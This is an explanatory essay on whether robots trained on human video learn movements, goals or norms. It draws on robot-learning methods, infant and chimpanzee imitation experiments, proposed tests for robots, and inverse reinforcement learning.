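# Do robots that learn from human video acquire human goals or only human movements?

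## What separates copying a movement, a goal and a norm?

Robot learning from human video is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train robots on recordings of people doing ordinary physical work, such as folding laundry or fitting cables. By late 2026 several companies were building their largest robot models this way. Whether such a robot is useful is a separate question from what it learns from the recordings. The recordings show people's movements, the results of those movements, and many customs about how a person ought to do the job. A robot might learn any of these without the others.

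Suppose a person carries a full mug of coffee from one end of a long table to the other. An open laptop sits in the middle, and the person takes the mug round the back of the table instead of over the laptop, then sets it down well in from the edge. A robot learns from a recording of this. Someone then moves the laptop to the back of the table, under the mug's original route, and leaves a phone charging where the laptop was. They also swap the table for a narrower one, so the spot where the person set the mug down is now two centimetres from the edge.

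A learner that copied the arm's path carries the coffee over the laptop, because the filmed path crosses it. A learner that copied the mug's final place moves it there in a straight line, over the phone, and leaves it on the old spot at the edge. A learner that copied the rule (keep liquid away from electronics, and back from edges) goes around the front, clear of both devices, and puts the mug down somewhere new, although nobody filmed that behavior.

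In the original room, a robot that copied the path and a robot that copied the rule would both go round the back. They would behave differently only if something in the room moved.

Roboticists faced a version of this choice long before the current models. *The Robot in the Crib* (Demiris and Meltzoff, 2008), which compares imitation in robots and infants, lists what a robot might retain from a demonstration: the entire sequence of postures, only the endpoint, or a few representative points. For the mug, that means the full sweep of the arm, the resting place, or perhaps the lift, the far corner of the detour and the set-down. None of these records the reason for the detour. The representative points preserve the detour but tie it to where the laptop stood during filming.

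### The psychologists' terms

Psychologists who study how children and animals learn from others distinguish imitation, which is copying the demonstrator's actions as well as the result, from emulation, which is bringing about the result by whatever means the learner has. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* describes this as a difference in attention. The imitator observes the sequence of actions and tries to perform it, while the emulator observes the outcome and tries to reach it. The robot that copied the mug's final place is an emulator, and the one that copied the arm's path is an imitator only if the mug also arrives. If it made the sweep with an empty gripper, it would have copied only the movement.

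Researchers disagree about whether emulation is the more intelligent of the two. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, the first accounts held that an emulator need not understand anyone's goal, since it can work from the visible result alone. Later experiments, in which toddlers completed actions that they had only seen fail, suggested that some emulators use more than the visible result. A robot that puts the mug in the right place may have used only the visible result, so its success doesn't show that it worked out what the person was trying to do.

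Over-imitation is copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. If the person had tapped the mug twice with a spoon before lifting it, an over-imitator would tap it too. Children do this readily (*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*), but apes tend to leave out a step when they can see it is useless (reviewed in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*).

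Over-imitation can preserve useful precautions. When nothing spills, carrying the mug around the laptop does no more to get it across the table, as far as anyone can see, than tapping the spoon does, so an efficient emulator would drop both. Precautions against rare accidents nearly always look like this on film, as extra effort with no benefit anywhere in the recording. A learner that drops every step that seems wasted will therefore probably drop precautions too, while one that copies everything will keep them along with the spoon-tapping but can't tell which steps are precautions.

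A goal here means an outcome that a learner keeps producing, using different movements, when circumstances change. If a cereal box is in the way, a robot with the goal of getting the mug to the far end goes round the box. If the mug starts on a shelf, the robot fetches it from there. This definition is purely behavioural, so a robot can have a goal without being conscious or wanting anything. A thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees on both mild and freezing nights meets a modest version of the definition.

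A norm is a shared standard for how something ought to be done, and breaking it counts as a mistake or a wrong. It involves other people who are ready to object when someone breaks it. Someone who swings a full mug over a colleague's laptop without spilling any has reached the goal, but still gets a disapproving look.

A safety convention is a customary way of acting that lowers the risk of harm, such as offering a knife handle first. Many safety conventions are also norms, but some norms have nothing to do with safety, such as clinking glasses before a drink in some groups. A robot could also lower the risk of damage by reliably keeping drinks away from electronics, without treating a lapse as a mistake. Safety conventions are therefore much easier to test in a machine than norms. An experimenter can check whether the robot keeps a mug clear of a phone even when going around it takes longer,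 without having to settle whether a robot can hold itself to a standard.

### How a robot learns from recordings

The part of a robot that learns is its policy, a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A developer guide from NVIDIA, which makes chips and robot models, lists a goal or instruction among a policy's inputs. "Goal" here means something the user supplies, such as the sentence "put the mug by the lamp". A policy can accept that sentence without having a goal in the behavioural sense.

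Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA builds on a model already trained on images and text, and it takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A newer design, the world action model, also predicts how the scene will change. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents this design as a way to overcome VLAs' difficulty with unfamiliar physical motions. A VLA's training on text makes it harder to attribute its behavior to video. Written warnings about spilling coffee on keyboards are common, so a robot that keeps a mug away from a laptop may have learned to do so from text rather than from video of a careful person.

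Engineers call a recording of someone performing a task a demonstration, whether it serves as training data or as an instruction. The standard way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, goes through the steps. The model receives the robot's state and the camera images at one moment of the recording. It outputs a prediction of the next action, for instance as a set of joint angles. The training procedure compares this with the action that the recording contains and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. In one common form, with observations *o* and recorded actions *a*, training searches for the policy π that minimises

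Σ ‖π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²

where the sum runs over every moment *t* of every demonstration. Most large robot models still scale up some version of this, according to *LDA-1B* (2026).

That sum has no term for where the mug should end up or for the laptop. Behaviour cloning can still pass on more than arm paths. If a thousand recordings each show the laptop in a different place, a policy that steers the arm around the laptop, wherever it is, will predict them better than any fixed path. With enough variety, training to match movements can produce behaviour that looks like following a rule. Recordings from one room cannot provide that variety, however many hours they cover. The dataset paper *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites scaling studies that fit this reasoning, in which a policy's ability to cope with new settings grew with the diversity of its data and not with volume alone. Those studies were about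 unfamiliar objects and environments, though, and precautions may be harder to learn.

Human footage enters the training mixture through cross-embodiment learning, which trains one policy on data from differently built bodies and treats a person's hand as another robot hand. In *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, the engineer Andrew O'Shei (2026) points out that video of hands lacks the joint torques, sense of touch and motor limits of any particular robot, but adds that it does show intent. The claim about intent is more doubtful, because when a hand takes a detour around a laptop, the camera records only the movement and the viewer infers the worry about the laptop.

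Training usually starts with pretraining on a very large and varied collection of data, followed by training on a smaller set of demonstrations close to the robot's own body and tasks. A growing number of systems then add trial and error. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the quantities for one project, EgoScale. Its developers began with 20,854 hours of egocentric (first-person) human video, with estimates of the hand's position in each frame. In a bridging stage, they then used about 50 hours of people working in gloves and wrist cameras placed to match the robot's, and about 4 hours of data from the robot itself. Before training on particular tasks began, the policy had received about 5,000 hours of human activity for every hour of robot activity.

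The amount of data used after pretraining varies a good deal. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of manipulation data collected without a robot body, then used a mixture that included more than 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. When pretraining is broad enough, a model can learn a new task from very few demonstrations. Docca reports in *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) that NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model from November 2026, averaged 71% success across 50 tasks with one demonstration of each, and 95% with five.

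The trial-and-error stage is reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, which further trains an existing policy against a reward. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, attempts the task many times. A reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. MicroAGI, an NVIDIA partner, has trained GR00T 2 this way in simulation so that a robot arm can swap Ethernet cables. Learning from a robot's own attempts can improve its performance substantially even without a standard RL recipe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, used models pretrained on human video to propose corrections for a robot's failures. Training on those corrections raised success from 40% to 81% across seven real-world tasks.

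The order of training matters because the target changes between stages. Behaviour cloning trains the robot to match how the person did the task, including the detour around the phone, while RL fine-tuning trains it to maximise a reward. If that reward depends only on whether the mug ends up at the far end of the table, reaching across the phone scores the same as going around it. If the reward also favours speed, reaching across scores higher.

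### Why engineers use human video

Language models could train on text from the internet. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Potter observes that no comparable public stock of robot data exists, and *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about data for dexterous manipulation.

The older remedy is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while the robot records data from its own joints and cameras. The data match the robot's abilities exactly, but every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what teleoperators record proves useful. Filming a person at work needs no robot. NVIDIA says it pretrained GR00T N1.7, an open VLA, on human recordings because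 they extend pretraining beyond what teleoperation can reach.

Collections of human video have grown very fast. EgoDex, which Apple researchers presented as a large-scale dataset in May 2025, holds about 800 hours. In November 2026 NVIDIA published Human-1M, which has 100,000 hours of first-person recordings with head and hand tracking and written annotations. O'Shei, relaying a post from the company's robotics account, puts the internal corpus behind the release at a million hours. Dyna Robotics (2026) had announced in August that it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of human first-person video.

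More footage makes robots more capable. In EgoScale, going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video raised average task completion from 0.30 to 0.71. The survey does not establish how much of that gain depends on the project's robot hand, which is built much like a human one. If the score also rises in rooms that differ from the training footage, that is evidence that the robot has not merely memorised arm paths. But the score cannot be used to distinguish a robot that copied the mug's destination from one that copied the rule about electronics, because both deliver the mug.

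That leaves three questions about any robot that learns from human video. Does it learn movements, goals, norms, or a mix that depends on the training method? How could an observer tell, when a robot that copies a path and one that copies a rule behave identically until someone moves the laptop? And if a robot does learn to go the long way round, what happens to that habit once it starts practising on its own, for a reward that may not take the habit into account?

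## What do children and apes copy when they watch someone act?

When a toddler watches an adult hang a loop on a hook and then does it too, we can't tell whether the child copied the movement or the goal, just as we couldn't with the robot and the mug. Psychologists have therefore designed demonstrations in which copying the movement and pursuing the goal would lead the child to do different things. The simplest way to do this is to have the adult fail.

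### Failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds on five objects that his laboratory had built, so no child could have played with them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart in two halves when pulled hard enough. Another was a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it. Ten children saw the experimenter succeed with each object. Ten others saw him try three times and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the beads fell just outside the cylinder. He gave no verbal or facial sign of having failed. A third group watched him handle the objects for the same length of time without trying to do anything in particular, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

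The children who had seen only failures completed the act on 80% of trials, slightly more often than the children who had seen it done (76%) and far more often than the two control groups (20% and 24%). A child who copied movements would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell instead. The children who had seen only failures took about five seconds on average to complete the act, and the videotapes showed little trial and error.

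With the third group, the experimenter made arbitrary movements while handling the objects, such as pressing the ends of the dumbbell inwards or sliding the loop along the top of a screen, and nine of the ten children copied at least one of them. So children of the same age, with the same toys, copied the experimenter's movements only when they couldn't see what the movements were for.

Meltzoff's second experiment tested whether the motion alone might suggest the goal. He used a mechanical device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slid off the end, much as the human hand had done. Of the thirty children who watched a person fail in this way, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the thirty who watched the device. Both displays held the children's attention more than 98% of the time. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret people, but not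 inanimate objects, as having goals. However, no group watched the device succeed, so the experiment can't rule out that toddlers simply learn less from machines, even when the result is in plain view.

There is also a simpler explanation for the first experiment. When beads repeatedly hit the rim of a cylinder, a child can see that the two objects go together, and may not need to think about what the adult wants. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, tested this with replicas of the five objects and forty infants of about 19 months. They repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions and added one in which the infants saw no hands and no attempt, only the beads lying beside the cylinder, then a screen, then the beads inside.

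| What the child saw | Completed the act within 20 s (Meltzoff) | Completed the act within 20 s (Huang and colleagues) | Completed it as the first action (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Three failures | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Start and end only | not tested | 48% | 26% |
| Handling without an attempt | 20% | 25% | 12% |
| No demonstration | 24% | not tested | not tested |

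Infants who had seen only the start and the end did about as well as infants who had watched someone try. This counts against Meltzoff's reading, and the results for first actions, in the last column, count against it more strongly. An infant who understands what the adult is trying to do should do it straight away, but on first actions the infants who saw failures did not do significantly better than those who saw aimless handling. However, with ten infants in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. The start-and-end group did not differ reliably from the handling group either.

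The infants who saw failures rarely copied the failed movement, which made up 6% of their first actions. On both readings, they used the demonstration to reach a result that nobody had shown them, whether by inferring the adult's intention or by noticing what the objects could do.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025), 72 infants aged 16 to 21 months completed half of the unfinished acts in the same task, which is close to the figure from Huang and colleagues and well below Meltzoff's. Age also matters. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier replication by Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in which 18-month-olds completed the failed acts but 12-month-olds seldom did.

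### The head touch and its critics

Researchers can also separate a movement from its goal by changing the reason for the movement. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult bend forward and switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her with her hands busy because she had wrapped herself in a cloth, pretending to be cold. The review *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that infants tended to use their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but their hands if hers had been busy.

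Gergely and colleagues reasoned that an adult who uses her head even though her hands are free presumably has some reason to, so the head action is worth copying. If she is clutching a blanket, her reason is obvious and doesn't apply to the infant. They therefore described early imitation as a "selective, inferential process". In a summary of this work, Gergely proposes that one-year-olds relate the action, the result and the constraints of the situation to one another, assuming that people reach their goals efficiently. He calls this the teleological stance. It doesn't require an infant to think about anybody's mind, which makes it easier to implement in a machine.

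The basic result has held up in other versions of the experiment. Twelve-month-olds copied an unusual action more often when the adult had freely chosen it than when a barrier had forced her to do it. *The direct perception hypothesis* reports that chimpanzees raised among people behave similarly, reaching the result in their own way more often when the reason for the demonstrator's movement is clear.

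Critics accept that the two groups of infants behave differently but doubt that the infants are reasoning. Infants may instead copy a movement when it matches one they can already make, which psychologists call motor resonance. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a lamp with the forehead usually has to put both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands is in the same posture, unlike the adult in the blanket.

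Paulus and colleagues (2011) tested a condition in which this explanation and the rational one predict different results. The adult rested both hands on the table with a ball in each. An infant who reasoned about constraints should not have copied the head touch, because her hands were occupied, but an infant guided by its own body should have, because her hands were in the supporting position. In another condition she held her hands up in the air. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reviews the experiment and reports that infants copied most often in the two conditions where her hands were on the table, either free or holding the balls. That paper's own study found that infants of 13 to 16 months could remember and reproduce a novel act, but it found no evidence of rational inference. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence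 for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that Paulus and colleagues' results have other possible explanations and don't support strong conclusions about how imitation develops.

A second alternative explanation is that the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may have distracted infants from what her head was doing. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* first replicated the original difference: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. The researchers then let another group get used to the occupied-hands set-up before the demonstration. Her hands were still occupied, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If the infants had been reasoning about her hands, familiarity should have made no difference. When the researchers instead added a distraction while her hands were free, 8 of 15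 infants copied. That rate falls between those in the two original conditions, but with groups this small the result could be due to chance.

The head-touch result replicates, but its best-known explanation is in some doubt. Children copied the same adult action differently when the situation around it changed, which a learner that only stored movements would not do. But a change in what the learner notices can also produce this pattern, and to an observer it looks like reasoning.

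Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) avoided the problem of unusual postures by changing only what was at the end of the movement. Infants of 12 and 18 months watched an adult make a toy mouse hop or slide across a mat. When the mouse ended up in a little house, the infants mostly just put it in the house. When the adult made the same movement with no house there, they were more likely to copy the hopping or sliding. Without a destination, the only thing the adult could have been trying to do was move the mouse in that way. Older children similarly copy an adult's choice of hand more faithfully when the adult touches a bare table than when the table has two dots to aim for.

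Distraction is possible here too, because an interesting object like a house might draw the infants' attention away from the hopping. Still, their behaviour fits what Meltzoff's third group did with the dumbbell. Infants seem to copy a movement most closely when they see no result that would explain it.

### Chimpanzees and the transparent box

Horner and Whiten (2005) gave chimpanzees and children a demonstration with both useful and useless steps. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then poked it into a second hole in the front and drew out a reward. The first step did nothing, because a false ceiling separated the top hole from the reward. Observers could see this when the box was transparent, but not when it was opaque.

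The chimpanzees, young wild-born animals living in an African sanctuary, copied both steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they skipped the top hole and went for the reward. Three- and four-year-old children copied both steps either way.

Chimpanzees can imitate, as children do, and not only emulate. When the box was opaque and they could not see which actions mattered, they reproduced the whole sequence. They dropped a step only when they could see that it was useless. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* summarises later work that extended the finding to bonobos and orangutans, though *The direct perception hypothesis* notes some dissent in the literature on chimpanzees.

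The children's behavior is puzzling because they had the same view into the box. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who watched someone twist a useless pin 16 times and then twisted it 161 times.

### Why do children copy useless steps?

Psychologists have proposed at least four explanations for over-imitation.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, they automatically, and sometimes wrongly, take that action to be part of how the object works. They called this automatic causal encoding. As evidence for it, children kept copying under time pressure, and even after being explicitly told not to.

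Whiten and others have defended a milder version, in which children don't need any particular belief about the mechanism. People usually have a reason for what they do, so a child does well to copy everything first and drop the useless parts later, through practice.

Over and Carpenter, in *The Social Side of Imitation*, argue instead that children often copy to be like the person they are watching, and to let that person know it. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box the long way and another open it the short way. The children used the long way more often when the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room.

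Kenward and also Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy have developed the remaining explanation, which is that children copy an action because they take it to be a norm. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may conclude that everyone who opens the box ought to tap it first, much as one shakes hands before sitting down. The child needn't think the tap opens the lid, or care much for the adult.

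These explanations make different predictions, and researchers have tested several of them. If children copy a useless step because they misunderstand the mechanism, they should think the step makes sense. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested this in 94 children aged five to eight, using objects that had almost no mechanism to misunderstand. In one trial, the demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, lifted the lid and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible, without saying how. Afterwards, the children rated each action on a five-point scale from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly).

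Of these children, 62% copied at least one useless action. Children who copied an action tended to rate it as sillier than children who left it out did. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance, so it is too weak to show that silliness encourages copying. But it is the opposite of what automatic causal encoding predicts, and so is the finding that older children copied more. Marsh and colleagues allow that causal confusion may matter more before the age of five.

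Their results give more support to the social explanations, though not consistently. Children who watched a live demonstrator copied an average of 2.9 useless actions out of five, against 1.2 for those who watched a video. (A robot trained on human video has no live demonstrator.) The researchers had also expected children to copy a useless action more if the demonstrator looked up at them just before doing it, but the older children copied it less. The researchers offer several explanations for this, all of which they describe as after the fact.

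#### Adults at the zoo

People may copy useless steps because a psychologist is watching and they assume they are supposed to. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher dressed as another visitor walked up to the box and slid a bolt off the top. She struck a stick against the false ceiling several times, then opened the door at the front and fished out a note. She laughed at the note, put everything back and moved out of the visitor's view.

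Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed at least some of the useless actions. Of 121 visitors who opened the box without seeing anyone else do it first, 18 performed any of those actions. Adults copied as much as children. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the visitors had realised they were in an experiment.

These results count against the idea that over-imitation is politeness towards experimenters. They are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the affiliative account, because the visitors copied a stranger who had shown no interest in them and had left. The results fit well with two other explanations. The visitors may have copied everything with a view to sorting it out later, or they may have thought that this was how one plays the game. The researchers did not ask the visitors why they had copied, which might have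 helped to separate these two explanations.

#### Copying someone unpleasant

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* presents a dual-process view meant to combine the accounts. On this view, a child who sees an action that looks as if it might do something, such as pressing a button on a box, copies it quickly and without question. If the action obviously does nothing, or the child learns of an easier way, the child stops to think, and social motives influence the child only at that point.

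To test this, the researchers had five-year-olds draw with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it away, and the third gave the victim a fresh one to colour. Then either the helper or the culprit showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, adding four useless actions: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a stick against the palm, and pressing a button. The child then tried it alone in the room. Afterwards, the other adult got a marble out without the useless actions, and the child had another turn.

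In the first round, as the dual-process view predicts, the children copied the helper and the culprit about equally; the slight difference in the helper's favor was not reliable. In the second round copying fell in both groups, and the falls did not differ reliably, although the theory predicts that children would keep copying the helper and drop the culprit's extra steps. The support for the theory comes from comparing each group with 28 children who had seen no demonstration. Children who had first watched the helper stayed above that baseline, and children who had first watched the culprit didn't. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one group can differ reliably from a baseline and another not, even when the two groups don't differ reliably from each other. The researchers describe their predictions as partly confirmed.

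The kind of action had the clearest effect on copying in the study. The statistical model estimated a 56% chance of copying for useless actions that touched the box and 10% for those that didn't. But some of this may not be copying. Half of the children who had seen no demonstration also pushed the lever, presumably because they recognized it as a lever. After a demonstration, 35 of 61 pushed it in the first round, which is only a slightly higher proportion. The button is better evidence of copying, since 45 of 61 children pressed it after a demonstration and only 3 of 28 did without one.

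Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, removed this kind of temptation. They gave 208 French and Serbian children, aged 5 to 12, a bottle with a small bucket inside, a pipe cleaner and a piece of string. Most failed to get the bucket out. Some of those who failed then watched an adult wind the string around the outside of the bottle and bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. About a third of these children wound the string around the bottle before they picked up the pipe cleaner. That is a smaller share than in most puzzle-box studies, but it is hard to explain as fiddling or as a belief that string on the outside lifts a bucket on the inside. The adult stopped after making the hook, so the children had to work out what it was for. Most of them did, and some of these also wound the string, so a child can evidently infer the unfinished goal and copy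 the pointless step in the same attempt.

#### Infants mostly leave the useless step out

Dragon and Poulin-Dubois tested whether their 16- to 21-month-olds over-imitated, as one might expect if over-imitation were automatic. The infants watched someone open three boxes, each with two useful actions and one useless one, such as tapping the top twice. They copied 89% of the useful actions and 16% of the useless ones. About 41% of the infants copied a useless action at least once. Counting similar actions and those done after finding the toy raised that share to 71%, but infants still copied only about a third of the useless actions on average.

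In this respect the infants behaved more like the chimpanzees than like four-year-olds. If children acquire the habit of copying everything in their first few years, it probably depends on something else that develops in those years, such as an interest in how other people think things should be done.

In the same study, the researchers also tried to test the affiliative account directly. The infants saw a woman and a humanoid robot each offer a toy, and the researchers took a preference for the woman's toy as a sign of social affiliation. They found no relation between this preference and over-imitation. However, the infants reached for the woman's toy 51% of the time, which is close to chance, so the measure may not have detected any affiliation. The lack of a relation is therefore only weak evidence against Over and Carpenter's account. Infants who completed many of the failed attempts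 they saw were also no more likely than others to copy useless steps (the correlation was 0.07). The two abilities may be separate, but the infants over-imitated so rarely that the low correlation is only weak evidence of this.

None of the four explanations accounts for all of these findings. Automatic causal encoding fits them worst, at least for school-age children. The normative account best explains why children copy a step they know is silly, and why they adjust to how a task is framed. They copy more useless steps when an adult introduces the activity by name ("this is how daxing is done") than when the adult invites them to open the box. They copy fewer when the useless step destroys something valuable that belongs to another person, and reflexive copying would not vary in either of these ways.

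One study also failed to support a prediction of the normative account. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, reasoned that a pointless action would look more like a custom when two people performed it together, so children would copy it more than when one person did it alone. They tested 101 children aged three to six and found similar rates of copying whether the children watched one person or two. The box used in the study was opaque, which gave the children less reason to regard any step as pointless.

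### From copying to correcting others

Copying alone can't establish that a child has learned a norm, because a child who taps the box may just have a private habit. A natural way to test for a norm is to let someone else get the action wrong and see whether the child objects.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested two- and three-year-olds. An adult showed the children a simple game with an invented name. A puppet then said it would play the game too, but did something different with the same objects. The children, especially the three-year-olds, objected and told the puppet how the game went. They objected much less when the puppet made the same movements without claiming to be playing the game, so they were evidently not just reacting to an unfamiliar movement.

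In that study the adult had introduced the game as a game, so the children might have learned the norm from what the adult told them. In Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), three-year-olds watched an adult perform a new action without mentioning rules and, in some conditions, without any sign of teaching. They still protested when a puppet did it differently, provided the adult had acted as though the action was familiar and established. If the adult seemed to be making it up on the spot, the children did not treat it as a rule.

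Nobody explains the rules in recordings of ordinary work. But if a three-year-old can recognise a custom from the manner of an action alone, then some of the information needed to learn customs is visible in those recordings. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes these results as showing that one deliberate performance of an unnecessary action is enough for a child to treat it as conventional. The later discussion of safety conventions considers whether a robot can extract this information from video.

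Children also protest when others fail to over-imitate. In studies by Kenward and by Keupp and colleagues, children saw an adult perform a useless step, then watched a puppet skip it and still get the reward. Many told the puppet that it had made a mistake. They did so when the adult had presented the sequence as a particular activity, but not when the point was simply to get the reward. Pure emulation would not explain these protests, because the puppet had found a better method.

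Over and Carpenter cite a study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) in which children protested when members of their own group broke a convention, but not when outsiders did. An outsider's unusual action is presumably just as unexpected, so the children had apparently learned whom the rule applied to.

Other apes show little sign of anything similar. Chimpanzee groups do have their own traditions, and techniques spread within them. But Over and Carpenter wrote in 2012 that there was no convincing evidence that chimpanzees feel pressure to do things as their group does. The transparent box results may reflect this difference, because a four-year-old who sees no use for a step might have another reason to copy it, while a chimpanzee would not.

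### Four tests for a robot

An experimenter could run versions of these experiments on a robot. Each needs a control, because nearly all the first results with children turned out to have simpler explanations than the researchers had hoped.

| Test | What the robot sees or meets | What the experimenter looks for | Control to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | A person tries to do something and never succeeds | Does it complete the act, or reproduce the failure? | The same objects with no attempt, and with only the start and end shown |
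| Changed constraint | A person acts in a roundabout way for a visible reason, which then disappears or changes | Does its movement change to suit the new situation? | A change in the scene that is equally noticeable but irrelevant to the reason |
| Needless step | A person includes a step that visibly adds nothing to the result | Does it keep the step or drop it? | The same objects with no demonstration |
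| Protest at a breach | Another agent omits or alters a customary step | Does it treat this as a mistake? | The same omission where the custom doesn't apply |

Moving the laptop in the mug example is a changed-constraint test, but the blanket experiments suggest how its result could be misread. A robot that changes its route after the laptop moves may be responding to the laptop's position, or it may be behaving differently because the scene no longer resembles its training data. Moving a harmless object, such as a cushion, by the same distance would help to tell these explanations apart.

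The needless-step test has no correct answer. A robot that drops the step behaves like the chimpanzees with the transparent box, and one that keeps it behaves like a four-year-old. Dropping the step is better for someone who wants an efficient robot, and keeping it is better for someone who hopes the robot will pick up precautions. The experimenter should also check what the robot does with no demonstration, since half of the undirected five-year-olds pushed the lever.

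The fourth test is the hardest to apply to robots. A policy that outputs only arm movements has no way to object, so the experimenter would have to give it one, for example by asking it to watch another robot and mark the errors. Even then, a system trained to predict what people do will assign a low probability to a missing step, whether or not leaving it out is wrong. The control with children was to show them the same omission in a setting where only the result mattered. They objected when the step belonged to the activity, but not in the control. If a robot flagged both omissions equally, it would be detecting that the step was unexpectedly missing, not that leaving it out was wrong.

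## Can a goal be read off from behaviour?

In all the tests on children, experimenters inferred a child's goal from what the child did. A robot that learns a goal from video has to make the same inference about the person on film, and an experimenter later has to make it about the robot. Behaviour usually isn't enough to identify a goal, and machine learning researchers have worked out fairly exactly when it is.

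Behaviour cloning doesn't attempt the inference at all. The squared-error sum given earlier is one case of a more general objective, in which training searches for the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *ℓ*)

The only new symbol is *ℓ*, the instruction. A policy scores well if it gives the recorded actions a high probability, and nothing else affects its score. If the person drops the mug at the end, the drop is one more action to predict. A policy cloned only from Meltzoff's failed attempts would score best by letting its gripper slip off the dumbbell.

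The instruction is an input to the model, and no term in the training loss measures whether the robot carried it out. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test in which there was a single object on the table and the instruction sometimes named a different one. A robot asked for ketchup when there is only a bag of coffee should do nothing, but current VLAs tended to grasp whatever was there.

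A cloned policy can still behave as if it had a goal, but only if its training recordings start from different places and reach the same outcome. Suppose a person always moves a mug some fraction *k* of the remaining distance towards a spot *g*, so that the recorded action at position *x* is *k*(*g* − *x*). If every recording starts from the same place, the data cover a single line across the table, and a policy can match them while doing anything elsewhere. If the recordings start from all over the table, a policy can match them only by moving towards *g* from everywhere. The robot will then correct its course if the mug is nudged, which meets the behavioural definition of a goal even though the training objective doesn't include one.

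In practice, variety may not be enough. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained VLAs in simulation to pick up a named object from among five. When each object stayed within a few centimetres of its usual place, a small model, SmolVLA, succeeded in 90% of trials. When the objects could be anywhere on the table, it succeeded in 2%, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference. A larger model, π0.5, succeeded in 6%. Scattering the objects removed the shortcut of going to the usual place, but the policies mostly failed to learn the task. This may be because the demonstrators were software agents that knew every object's exact position, while the VLAs had to work it out from images.

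### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning does attempt the inference. It looks for the reward that the observed behaviour would maximise, where a reward is a number attached to each state of the world, such as "mug above the laptop". Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards qualify. Let *D* be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the person acts as observed, and *A* the same table for some alternative action. A reward *R* explains the behaviour if and only if, for every alternative,

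(*D* − *A*)(*I* − γ*D*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*D*)⁻¹*R* gives the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards. So the condition is that departing from the observed behaviour for one step never increases this total.

If *R* is the same in every state, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. With this reward, a person doesn't care what happens to the coffee or the laptop, and so has no reason to avoid the long way round. Many other rewards also satisfy the condition. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that gives the observed actions the largest advantage over the alternatives, with a preference for rewards that are zero in almost every state. This is a sensible way to choose among the rewards, but it adds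 no evidence about the person.

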